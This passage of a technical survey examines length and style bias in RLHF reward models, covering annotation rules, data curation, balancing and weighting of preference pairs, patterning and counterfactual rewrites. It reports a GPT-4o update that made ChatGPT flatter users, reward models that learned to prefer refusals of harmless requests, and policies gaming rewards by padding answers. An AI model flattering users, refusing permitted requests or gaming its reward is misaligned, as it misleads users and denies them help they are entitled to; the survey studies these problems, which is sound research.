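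The way the team processed the labels makes this worse. At least three people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 that had no zero, so nobody could declare a tie. The label was the rounded average of the three votes closest to one another, and the team left pairs that rounded to zero out of training. Suppose three annotators find two answers equally good and each picks one at random as "slightly better". Three quarters of such pairs will round to zero and drop out. If all three instead choose by the same rule about length, every such pair stays in, with a label based on length alone. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset with nearly the same procedure, 22% of pairs rounded to zero.

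Instructions can also make a surface feature part of what counts as quality. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators judge code answers partly on whether they contain enough comments. A reward model trained on those labels should prefer commented code, and removing that preference would go against the instructions.

Better guidance mainly helps annotators to judge quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had people clean existing preference data under three conditions and trained a reward model on each result. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also saw a description of what a good answer to that prompt needed, and by 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol that included search engines and other tools for checking facts and code. When labels follow quality more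 closely, surface cues explain less of them, though this experiment did not measure reliance on style separately.

### Separate ratings for verbosity and correctness

In the HelpSteer datasets, annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An annotator who can rate verbosity separately has less reason to let it affect the helpfulness rating.

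In HelpSteer2, the reward model has five outputs, one per rating, and the score used for training a policy is

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

This score can still depend on length even though it leaves out verbosity. If annotators rate longer answers as more helpful, the helpfulness output learns to do the same, so avoiding a length bias depends on the ratings themselves. The correlation of 0.06 is encouraging, but it was measured across all answers pooled together, not on the differences within pairs. Some of the ratings also overlapped, with helpfulness and correctness correlating at 0.94.

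Wang and colleagues then used this score as the reward to train a Llama 3 70B model with PPO. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts graded by GPT-4 Turbo, the average answer shortened from 1,514 to 1,497 characters, while the grade rose from 7.96 to 8.13. PPO had more than doubled answer length in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment. The result is promising, but Wang and colleagues did not run a comparison with an ordinary reward trained on the same answers, and 64 training steps may be too few to reveal a weak preference for length. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

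The answers in HelpSteer2 were not matched on length. None of the collection efforts described here gathered length-matched pairs and then trained a policy on the resulting reward, so predictions about how a policy behaves outside a length band are still theoretical.

HelpSteer2-Preference later compared a model that predicted all five ratings with one that predicted only helpfulness, using the same data. The first scored 92.4% on RewardBench and the second 93.0%. The extra ratings did not improve general judgement, but RewardBench doesn't separate style from correctness, so it would not have shown a gain in robustness to style.

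### Asking for reasons

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also wrote a short justification of each choice, and they mentioned style in 5.9% of them. This may mean that style rarely affected their choices or that they rarely noticed when it did. Training on the justifications did not help. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%.

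Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had already used reasons more directly. They asked people which features had mattered, treated the unmentioned ones as irrelevant, and swapped those between the two options while keeping the label. If someone prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ because of the first number, then ⟨0, 2⟩ should also beat ⟨10, 1⟩. In the linear model, each swap turns Δs into −Δs and leaves Δc unchanged, so μs and Σcs are both zero over the original and swapped pairs together, and the attribute gets no weight. A feature that does matter, but that nobody thought to mention, may lose its weight as well.

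In their user study, 36 people compared imaginary mushrooms. Those who also named the relevant features gave answers that produced a more accurate reward from the same number of comparisons. They did not take significantly longer, though with 12 people per group only a large difference would have been detectable. But the participants knew exactly which features mattered, because they were applying scoring rules that the researchers had given them. Peng and colleagues point out that the swap may be difficult in text, where one cannot simply exchange a property such as toxicity between two answers.

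Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use the reason to constrain the reward instead. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each option, in this case a recorded movement of a simulated robot, as a vector φ. A frozen language model turns the stated reason into a vector ψ. The method then splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

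φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Multiplying each part by a vector for the task gives two partial rewards that sum to the total. The loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula only to the first. In the stricter version of the method, the loss also penalises any difference between the two movements in the second partial reward, so that features unrelated to the reason cannot explain the label.

In the main test, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, that cube was always red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, and the reason for each preference was always that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often each reward model still ranked the right movement higher.

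| Reward model | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one task | 54% | 83% |
| Ordinary, both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons added as an extra loss | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |

Adding the reasons without the split made little difference. ReCouPLe still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason. Policies trained on its rewards also succeeded more often than the alternatives after the swap.

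Yet nothing in the projection prevents the model from encoding colour along the reason's axis. Hwang and colleagues attribute the success to the same reason recurring in tasks where colour and size are linked in opposite ways. The method therefore still needs some data in which the attribute and quality don't go together. With four tasks, the ordinary model improved to 71% on picking without any reasons, against 77% for ReCouPLe. On a pulling task, the ordinary model scored 91% and ReCouPLe 86%.

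These experiments used synthetic reasons. People's actual reasons for preferring a piece of writing are messier, and a reason such as "it is more thorough" may already partly reflect length.

### Who judges which answers

When readers choose what they read, their ratings reflect who they are as well as what the text is like. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, give the example of people who seek out hate speech and also rate it highly. If texts are instead assigned at random, the text a reader sees is independent of the ratings that reader would give to each text, so a text's average rating estimates the average that the whole population of readers would give it.

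That average still includes the population's tastes. If most readers like long answers, random assignment measures that preference accurately and passes it on to the reward. It also doesn't separate length from accuracy within a text. Lin and colleagues also require that the policy never write a text that readers had no chance of being assigned. They expect this to hold in practice, but if the assigned texts were limited to a length band, a policy that writes longer ones would violate it.

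Chatbot Arena comes close to random assignment, because visitors write a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous models that the site selects. Liu and colleagues used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of about 40 open datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting human preferences, scoring 69.4% on a test that also consists of Arena votes, but it scored only 58.4% on RM-Bench. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 65.5% on the preference test and 70.4% on RM-Bench. The RM-Bench scores average over all three splits, so some of the gap there may come from weak judgement of correctness rather than from style.

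Assigning pairs by expertise gives up random assignment for better judgement. HelpSteer3 required a relevant degree for science questions and fluency for other languages. One company supplied the annotators for the multilingual part and another supplied the rest. The multilingual votes cluster around "no difference", while the others cluster around a clear preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

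Approval ratings from a deployed assistant have none of these controls. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 25 April 2025, that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. One of the update's several changes was to add a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

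Before the release, A/B tests, which assign users to versions at random, had also looked favourable. Randomisation could not reveal the problem, because the users who tried the new version did like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and released the model anyway.

### Curating 40 million pairs

Many developers filter existing data instead of collecting new pairs under tighter rules, and Wang and colleagues describe such curation as industry practice. Liu and colleagues built the largest open example, the dataset behind Skywork-Reward-V2, by gathering 40 million public pairs and keeping 26 million.

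In the first stage, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Language models labelled other pairs, using prompts that included similar human-verified examples. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and fetched similar unverified pairs for labelling. The second stage was automatic and kept a pair if the original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified data and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. Neither stage removed pairs specifically because of their length or formatting.

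| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

In the best of these RM-Bench results, the gap between Easy and Hard falls from 47 points to 10.5. Gemma 2 9B also scored higher with curated data, averaging 86.1 when Liu and colleagues trained it on the curated pairs and 66.9 when Wang and colleagues trained it on the older Skywork pairs. But the three V2 models in the table were trained on identical pairs, and their gaps range from 10.5 to 35.5 points. Models trained on clean data can evidently still rely on style, and the weakest model relies on it most, as one would expect if models use style as a substitute for quality they cannot detect.

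Adding more pairs without filtering them did little. In an early version of the dataset, eight rounds of adding unfiltered pairs brought the average benchmark score to 72.2, while filtering brought it to 79.0. Adding back discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised it to 83.0. The same kind of filtering without any human guidance brought the score to only 74.2.

Liu and colleagues also asked people to check the filter's decisions. These reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it flipped, compared with 71% and 60% when two earlier Skywork reward models did the filtering. This agreement cannot establish that the filter reduces spurious correlations, although the paper takes it as evidence, because people may have the same spurious preferences. The Hard scores are better evidence. Policies trained on the new reward also did better. A Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged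 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, against 34.4 with the older 27B reward model. The comparison doesn't include answer lengths, so we can't tell from it whether the policy padded its answers.

Filtering works when the fault lies in particular pairs, which was not the case for sycophancy in OLMo 3's data. Blank and colleagues compared the change DPO had made in the model's internal activations with the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, then removed the pairs that matched the change most closely. Dropping 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour, but dropping 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. Under OLMo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 pairs that a different method ranked as most sycophantic produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

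About 75,000 random delta-learning pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, so a developer could randomly discard over 70% of the dataset without making the model less sycophantic. Each pair contributes a little evidence about which model wrote the better answer, and any large sample contains enough of that evidence to produce the effect. Changing the models that write the answers removes that evidence.

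## Balancing, matching and weighting the pairs one has

A developer who must use existing pairs can still choose which ones to train on and how heavily to weight each one. The simplest methods need only the label and the length difference within each pair. They work just as well for any other attribute a program can count, such as bullet points.

### Three procedures

Balancing by dropping pairs makes the chosen answer shorter as often as it is longer, at every size of gap:

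1. For each pair, compute d, the length of the chosen answer minus the length of the rejected one.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by d, for example bins ten tokens wide.
3. Compare each bin with its mirror image, such as +20 to +30 with −30 to −20, and drop random pairs from the fuller bin until the two are equal.
4. Train the reward model on the remaining pairs.

Matching is simpler. One sets a tolerance, say 100 tokens, and drops every pair whose answers differ by more than that, whichever answer won.

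Weighting keeps all the pairs:

1. Compute d and group the pairs by the size of the gap, ignoring its sign.
2. In each group, find p, the share of pairs in which the longer answer won.
3. Give a pair the weight 1/(2p) if the longer answer won and 1/(2(1 − p)) if the shorter one did.
4. Multiply each pair's loss by its weight during training.

These are inverse-probability weights, so a pair counts more when its outcome is rarer among pairs with the same length gap. Within each group, wins by longer answers and wins by shorter answers then have the same total weight.

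Dropping pairs keeps a fraction 2(1 − p) of them when p is above one half and the same in every group. Weighting keeps every pair, but unequal weights make every average noisier. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average. Here it is 4p(1 − p) times the actual number of pairs.

| Longer answer wins | Pairs left after dropping | Effective sample after weighting |
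|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% |

Both procedures lose little at the mild imbalances found in most preference data. When the longer answer wins 90% of pairs, weighting counts each pair that the shorter answer won nine times as much as each of the others, so a few mislabelled pairs among them can badly distort the reward model. How much data matching discards depends on how widely lengths vary. Wang and colleagues found that the two answers differ by fewer than 30 words in 17,029 of the 74,508 Skywork pairs, so a tolerance of 30 words would keep only 23%.

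Weighting may lose its advantage over dropping when training is long. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared the two on image classifiers, using the error on the group of images each classifier handled worst. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, this worst-group error was 15.1% for a large network trained on a balanced subset. It was 25.6% for a small network trained with weights, and higher still for larger weighted networks. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that weighting can work too, but only if training stops at the right moment. A large network can eventually fit every training example, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by nine changes little. Developers usually train reward models for only one or two passes over the data, which limits the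 problem.

### Estimating the weights, or solving for them

Groups based on length alone may be too coarse. Longer answers might win 80% of the time on history questions and 40% on requests for a slogan, and a developer may want balance within each kind of prompt. If the developer groups pairs by many characteristics, each group has too few pairs to estimate the probability by counting. The developer then estimates it with a statistical model, often a logistic regression, and uses its inverse as the weight.

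Inverting estimated probabilities to get weights magnifies errors in the estimates. Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues (2021), in *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference*, give the example of two cases, each with a true probability of 0.05. If the model estimates 0.01 for one and 0.09 for the other, the first gets nine times the weight of the second, although each estimate is off by only 0.04. Analysts therefore check whether the weighted data are balanced, and often have to change the model.

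The alternative is to solve for weights that meet the balance conditions directly. Entropy balancing, as Lin, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Approach for Causal Inference at Scale*, set it out, picks the weights closest to equal among all those that satisfy the conditions. For preference pairs, the simplest version is to minimise

Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢdᵢ = 0, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0.

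In the solution, each wᵢ is proportional to exp(−ξdᵢ), so gradient descent only has to find one number, ξ. Each further condition adds one more number to find. The method runs on datasets of up to 100 million units.

A condition on the average length difference can still leave length predictive of which answer was chosen. Suppose the chosen answer is 10 tokens longer in nine pairs and 90 tokens shorter in the tenth. The average difference is zero, but the longer answer is chosen in 90% of pairs. A purely linear reward model could not exploit this, but a neural network can learn to reward small amounts of extra length and penalise large ones. Imposing a separate condition for each size of gap prevents this and amounts to the binned procedure.

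### What balancing did in 2023

Singhal and colleagues ran the first thorough test of length balancing in RLHF, using Llama 7B models. They had already shown how much of PPO's apparent success came from length.

They began by sorting answers from before and after PPO into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward within each band, where gains cannot come from writing longer answers. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82, and about 2% of that gain (0.02) occurred within bands. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that the two sets barely overlap in length, so the 2% figure rests on few answers. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15%.

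Next they replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has the target length L. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the ordinary PPO policy. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

The judges in these comparisons were language models simulating human annotators, and they may have favoured length. Such a bias cannot fully explain the length-trained policy's results, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the policy's (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy gained length through more descriptive writing. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy won only 53%.

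Singhal and colleagues tried to keep PPO from lengthening answers by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, deducting reward for length and removing long answers from training. Answers still ended up longer than the starting model's, and the last two measures often stopped the policy from improving. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, so the added length probably came from the reward model and its data.

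They then balanced the pairs by dropping some of them, using bins of ten tokens. They also tried an augmentation called random pairing, which adds 25% more pairs. Each added pair labels the rejected answer to one prompt as preferred over a chosen answer to a different prompt. A reward model can only get these pairs right by checking whether the answer fits the prompt. Rejected answers also tend to be shorter, so the added pairs probably offset some of the original length imbalance.

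In the table below, accuracy is on held-out pairs, and the correlation is between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt. The last column shows how often the simulated judges preferred the policy to the one from ordinary PPO.

| Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's average length | Preferred to ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, ordinary | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
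| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | none reported | none reported |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack Exchange, ordinary | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack Exchange, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack Exchange, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD, ordinary | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

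On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with about 1,600 test pairs. Always picking the longer answer would have scored about 56%. The model had probably learned little about WebGPT answers apart from their length. Lost data is an unlikely explanation, because about 89% of the pairs remained if the imbalance was similar in every bin.

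The Stack Exchange result is the best evidence in favour of balancing. The balanced policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, which averaged 203 tokens, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO. Part of that advantage may come from the 256-token limit on generation, which must have cut off most of the ordinary policy's answers while letting most of the balanced policy's answers finish. The random-pairing policy ran into the same limit and still won 58%, so its improvement came from something other than length.

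On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation between reward and length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. The confident rankings, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length, which suggests that a small number of easy pairs taught the model to rely on length. Yet a reward model trained on only the low-confidence half of the RLCD pairs, which excludes the easy ones, still had a correlation of 0.57.

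The RLCD results also show that these correlations are a poor predictor of how long a policy's answers will be. Random pairing lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the resulting policy wrote longer answers than the one trained with ordinary PPO. The policy trained with balancing wrote shorter answers, even though the correlation was still 0.62.

### Why balancing can produce a penalty on length

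Based on the linear model from earlier, correlations of −0.13 and −0.09 may accompany a substantial penalty, even though they look like success with a slight overshoot. Singhal and colleagues did not test this inference.

Balancing sets μs to zero, which in the running example gives weights of −0.533 on the attribute and 1.067 on quality if everything else stays the same. The second of the two training equations then reads

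0.5 θc + θs = 0.

Balancing forces score differences and attribute differences to have zero covariance across the training pairs. Quality alone would make this covariance positive, so the attribute has to get a negative weight that cancels the effect of quality.

The penalty becomes visible when quality and length are less correlated. They may well be less correlated among eight answers that one policy writes to one prompt than among training pairs drawn from different sources. If the correlation between quality and length is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same weights give a correlation of about −0.2 between score and length.

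Holding everything else fixed is a simplification, because the pairs that balancing drops are ones in which the longer, usually better, answer won. Dropping them lowers μc as well. Bayes' rule gives the combined effect without any linear approximation. If longer answers win with probability p at a given gap, balancing lowers the log-odds of a longer answer winning by

log [p / (1 − p)],

whatever the two answers contain. That is 0.41 when p is 60% and 2.2 when it is 90%. Weighting has the same effect as dropping. In the running example with μs = 0.3, length alone predicts the label with a weight of 0.6, so balancing moves the attribute's weight from 0.267 to −0.333 and leaves the weight on quality at 0.667. The ratio is the same as before. An extra unit of the attribute costs an answer half as much as an extra unit of quality earns it.

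This handicap is right if annotators simply like long answers and length is unrelated to quality, because length then predicts their choices only through that taste, which balancing removes. But if annotators judge only quality and better answers happen to be longer, the handicap is a mistake. The reward model would have learned weights of 0.8 on quality and 0 on length from the original data, and balancing changes them to 0.8 and −0.4. The harm falls on prompts that call for a long answer, where length balancing more than doubled the failure rate, according to evidence that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites.

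The handicap arises because these procedures select or weight pairs by their labels. In causal inference, as Ben-Michael and colleagues describe it, weights usually depend on the characteristics of the cases and never on the outcome. Preference pairs can be weighted the same way, so that long answers are no better than short ones on average, without looking at which answer won. This sets Σcs to zero. If annotators judge only quality, μs is then zero too, and the attribute gets no weight. If annotators also like length, the reward model still learns that preference, but balancing the labels after this first step would remove only that preference.

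This is difficult because it requires a measure of quality separate from the label, such as unit tests for code or a rating for correctness. It also requires enough answers that are short and good, or long and bad. Without such a measure, developers mostly use only labels and length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), for instance, samples equally from pairs where the longer answer was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was, and adds a length penalty to the loss.

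### Matching in a released model

Matching selects pairs by their difference in length, regardless of which answer won, so it doesn't create this handicap. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models of that name, describes using matching in the preference data that Blank and colleagues later examined for sycophancy. Those pairs favoured long answers because the strong model in the delta-learning half wrote longer answers than the weak one, and the GPT-4.1 judge used for most of the other pairs tended to prefer longer answers.

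The developers limited the length gap to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. They left the other pairs alone because longer answers help with reasoning tasks. They tried several limits and chose among the trained models by benchmark scores, answer length and their own impression of the outputs. The length-limited data led to lower benchmark scores after DPO but a better model after the reinforcement learning that followed. This is some evidence from real policies that the limit helps, although the developers chose the model partly by taste. Another team might have abandoned the limit after seeing the lower DPO scores.

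Matching on length does nothing about other attributes, and this same dataset made the model more sycophantic.

### Patterning

All of these procedures require the developer to name the attribute. Another approach weights each pair by its measured effect on the trained model, but this can create a new imbalance if used carelessly. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used several methods to estimate which of 155,000 human-labelled pairs were most valuable and kept the top 10%. The shorter answer won in 40.3% of all pairs, but in 80.6% of those selected by TracIn, a popular method, and in 57.2% and 45.3% of those selected by two others. The audit covers only the selected pairs, so it does not show whether reward models trained on them came to favour short answers.

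Patterning, which Wang and colleagues applied to reward models in September 2026, shifts the data on purpose. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way. Here that was Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs.
2. Create 400 slightly different versions of it by adding noise to its weights, while pulling them back towards the trained model and towards a low training loss.
3. For every version, record the loss on each training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench.
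4. Check which losses move together. If versions that do better on some pair also tend to do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard.
5. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and compute the smallest change in the pairs' weights that would achieve it if their effects simply added up.
6. Train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

The quantity in step 4 is the susceptibility of a split to a pair. It is minus the covariance, across the versions, between the loss on the split and the loss on the pair relative to the average pair. A susceptibility of −0.03 for Hard means more weight on the pair should lower the Hard loss.

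A model that uses length as a shortcut gets Easy pairs right partly for the wrong reason, so Wang and colleagues aimed for worse results on Easy. Their main target was to change the three losses in the ratio +2, −1 and −2. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs and used the absolute values of the weights. The changes are far too large for their effects simply to add up, so the calculation gives only a direction, and the researchers found a workable strength by trial.

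| Reward model (Gemma 2 9B, five runs) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterned, three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterned, fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, Hard rose by 14.2 points, Easy fell by 14.0, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4. The gain on Hard is about as large as the best one reported for SteerRM, which corrects reward models that are already trained. Normal, where both answers have the same style, fell slightly, so the new model is less influenced by style but no better at recognising a correct answer. Patterning also reduced the weight of some pairs that plainly teach quality. In one part of Skywork, for example, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers and a raw base model wrote the rejected ones, but these pairs lost weight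 because they helped Easy more than Hard.

The results also differed widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. In chat, the model's score fell from 90.5 to 65.5 on Easy and rose from 29.9 to 65.9 on Hard, so the gap almost disappeared. In code, the gap stayed at 44 points. RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown, but the weights mainly adjusted for length. Among pairs of similar length, they had almost no relation to lists or headers.

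### A side effect on harmless requests

Accuracy fell most on the part of RM-Bench where the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong answer refuses to help while the correct one helps. On the Easy pairs of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because each weight belongs to a specific pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half its length. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, so their labels were swapped and they taught the reward model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained the model, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, and the gain on Hard was slightly larger than before.

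This is overcorrection. Helping takes more words than refusing, so a method that discourages length also discourages helping. The finer target, which sets separate goals for five kinds of prompt, avoided most of the harm, lowering accuracy on these pairs by only 1.7 points. But it gained less on Hard (10.2 points) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points).

### Could weighting by length do the same?

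The weights correlate more strongly with the difference in word count (−0.23) than with any other surface feature Wang and colleagues measured, so they tested weights based on length alone. In a single run, Easy fell to 46.3 and Hard rose to 72.0, reversing the bias. The RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points.

The comparison is less favourable to patterning than it appears, because the length-only weights were extreme. For pairs within one standard deviation of the average length difference, they changed with length about nineteen times as steeply as patterning's weights do on average. A pair got a negative weight, which reverses its label, once the chosen answer's extra length was just 0.4 standard deviations above average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that less extreme weights might give a better compromise. Inverse-probability weights would be a fairer comparison, since they are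 never negative.

Length weights take almost no compute, whereas estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Reusing the resulting weights on other models spreads out that compute. Weights computed on Gemma 2 9B raised Hard by 16.0 points on the 2B model and by 13.6 on the 27B model, with RewardBench 2 losses of 3.2 and 2.2 points. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore capture something about the data that matters to related models, but a developer working with another model family would probably have to compute new ones.

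### What a gain on RM-Bench can establish

Patterning uses the RM-Bench losses to set its weights, and Wang and colleagues then report accuracy on the same prompts. They also used RM-Bench results to choose the target and its strength. A rise in Hard accuracy is therefore evidence that weighting the data can steer a reward model towards a chosen measurement, but weaker evidence that the model has stopped relying on style in general.

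GPT-4o wrote the concise and plain versions of RM-Bench's answers, and weights tuned to its way of shortening text may do less to counter other kinds of padding. This is a bigger concern than memorising the test, because the three-part target contains only three numbers, which leaves little room to fit individual questions. A second benchmark with independently written styles would test whether the weights also work on other kinds of padding, provided that nobody consulted it while choosing the target.

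RewardBench 2 only partly fills that role. Wang and colleagues didn't use its questions to compute the susceptibilities, but they did consult its scores when choosing the target. The length cue in its Focus subset could also hide losses on other subsets when the scores are averaged.

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these reward models, but they name measurements of the policy itself as a natural next target for patterning. It remains open whether a policy trained on the patterned reward would write more concisely or learn that a short refusal is often the safer way to a high score. The 2023 RLCD results are a reason for caution, because a reward model with a much weaker link to length produced a wordier policy.

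## Adding rewritten answers that change one attribute at a time

Dropping or weighting pairs cannot add a combination that the data lack, such as answers that are short but complete. A language model can write the missing answers if it is instructed to change one attribute of an existing answer and keep the content. The value of these counterfactual rewrites depends on how well the model follows that instruction.

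### Two kinds of constructed pair

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, build two kinds of pair from the same answers. One of their examples is an answer about a singer's career, which opens as follows in three versions:

| Version | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | "You're right, it was his fourth studio album." |
| Same content, longer | "You are absolutely correct, it was indeed his fourth studio album." |
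| Similar length, different content | "You're correct, it was his fifth studio album." |

The longer version has the same claim as the original, while the last version has a different claim but is about as long as the original.

In the linear model, a same-content pair has Δc = 0, so what the reward model learns from it about the attribute depends only on its label. If the developer labels the two versions a tie, the attribute's weight moves towards zero. If the developer always marks the shorter version as chosen, the reward model learns to penalize length. Suppose the developer adds same-content pairs to the running example, equal in number to the original pairs, and their attribute differences have a mean absolute value of 0.8 and a mean square of 1. If the developer always chooses the version with less of the attribute, the weight on quality rises from 0.667 to 1.2 and the weight on the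 attribute falls from 0.267 to −0.8.

A same-attribute pair has Δs = 0, so it gives no direct information about the attribute, but it can still lower the attribute's weight. Suppose the developer adds as many of these pairs as there are originals, with quality differences of the same sizes and the better answer always chosen. The weight on quality rises to 1.2 and the weight on the attribute falls to 0, because quality now fully explains why answers with the attribute won more often in the original pairs. The attribute's weight reaches exactly zero only because of the numbers in this example, and the added pairs help only if the reward model can detect the difference in content.

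### From one answer to a labelled pair

Kim and colleagues' procedure for length has five steps:

1. Choose the answers. From 699,000 public preference pairs, they kept those in which the longer answer had won and the two lengths fell into different bands, then drew 50,000 at random.
2. Rewrite them. GPT-4o-mini changed the length by adding or removing filler, repetition and redundant phrases, by paraphrasing, or by changing the format. In separate rewrites it kept the length and removed details or swapped facts. This gave about 945,000 pairs.
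3. Check the rewrites. A small classifier judged whether each one had kept the original meaning, or had changed it where it was supposed to.
4. Assign the labels.
5. Train the reward model on the 412,000 pairs that remained after selection.

A reward model labels the length rewrites. Suppose annotators preferred a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini cuts A to B's length, and a reference reward model compares the shortened A with B. If the model ranked the full A above B but ranks the shortened A below it, Kim and colleagues conclude that A was preferred for its length, and they add a pair that labels B as better than the shortened A. They did this for the 47% of original pairs in which more than half of the rewrites reversed the model's ranking.

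That conclusion is open to doubt because the annotators had also preferred A, and the cut may have removed what they liked about it. The new label then overrides their preference based on the output of a 3-billion-parameter model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting only the rejected answer. They take a pair in which neither answer has the attribute and have GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The label stays correct unless the rewrite makes the rejected answer better than the chosen one. But the attribute is always in the rejected answer of these pairs, so the reward model learns to penalise it, when ignoring it may have been enough. They fine-tuned already trained Skywork reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples to keep the training data close to normal conversation.

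Both methods require the developer to name the nuisance attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that varies quality instead. Crome uses a language model to identify which quality attributes matter for the task, such as factual accuracy. The language model then improves a weak answer on one of these attributes, or worsens a strong answer on one, and the better version is labeled as chosen. Crome keeps only the constructed pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence, and trains on them together with the original data.

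### Borrowing answers from other prompts

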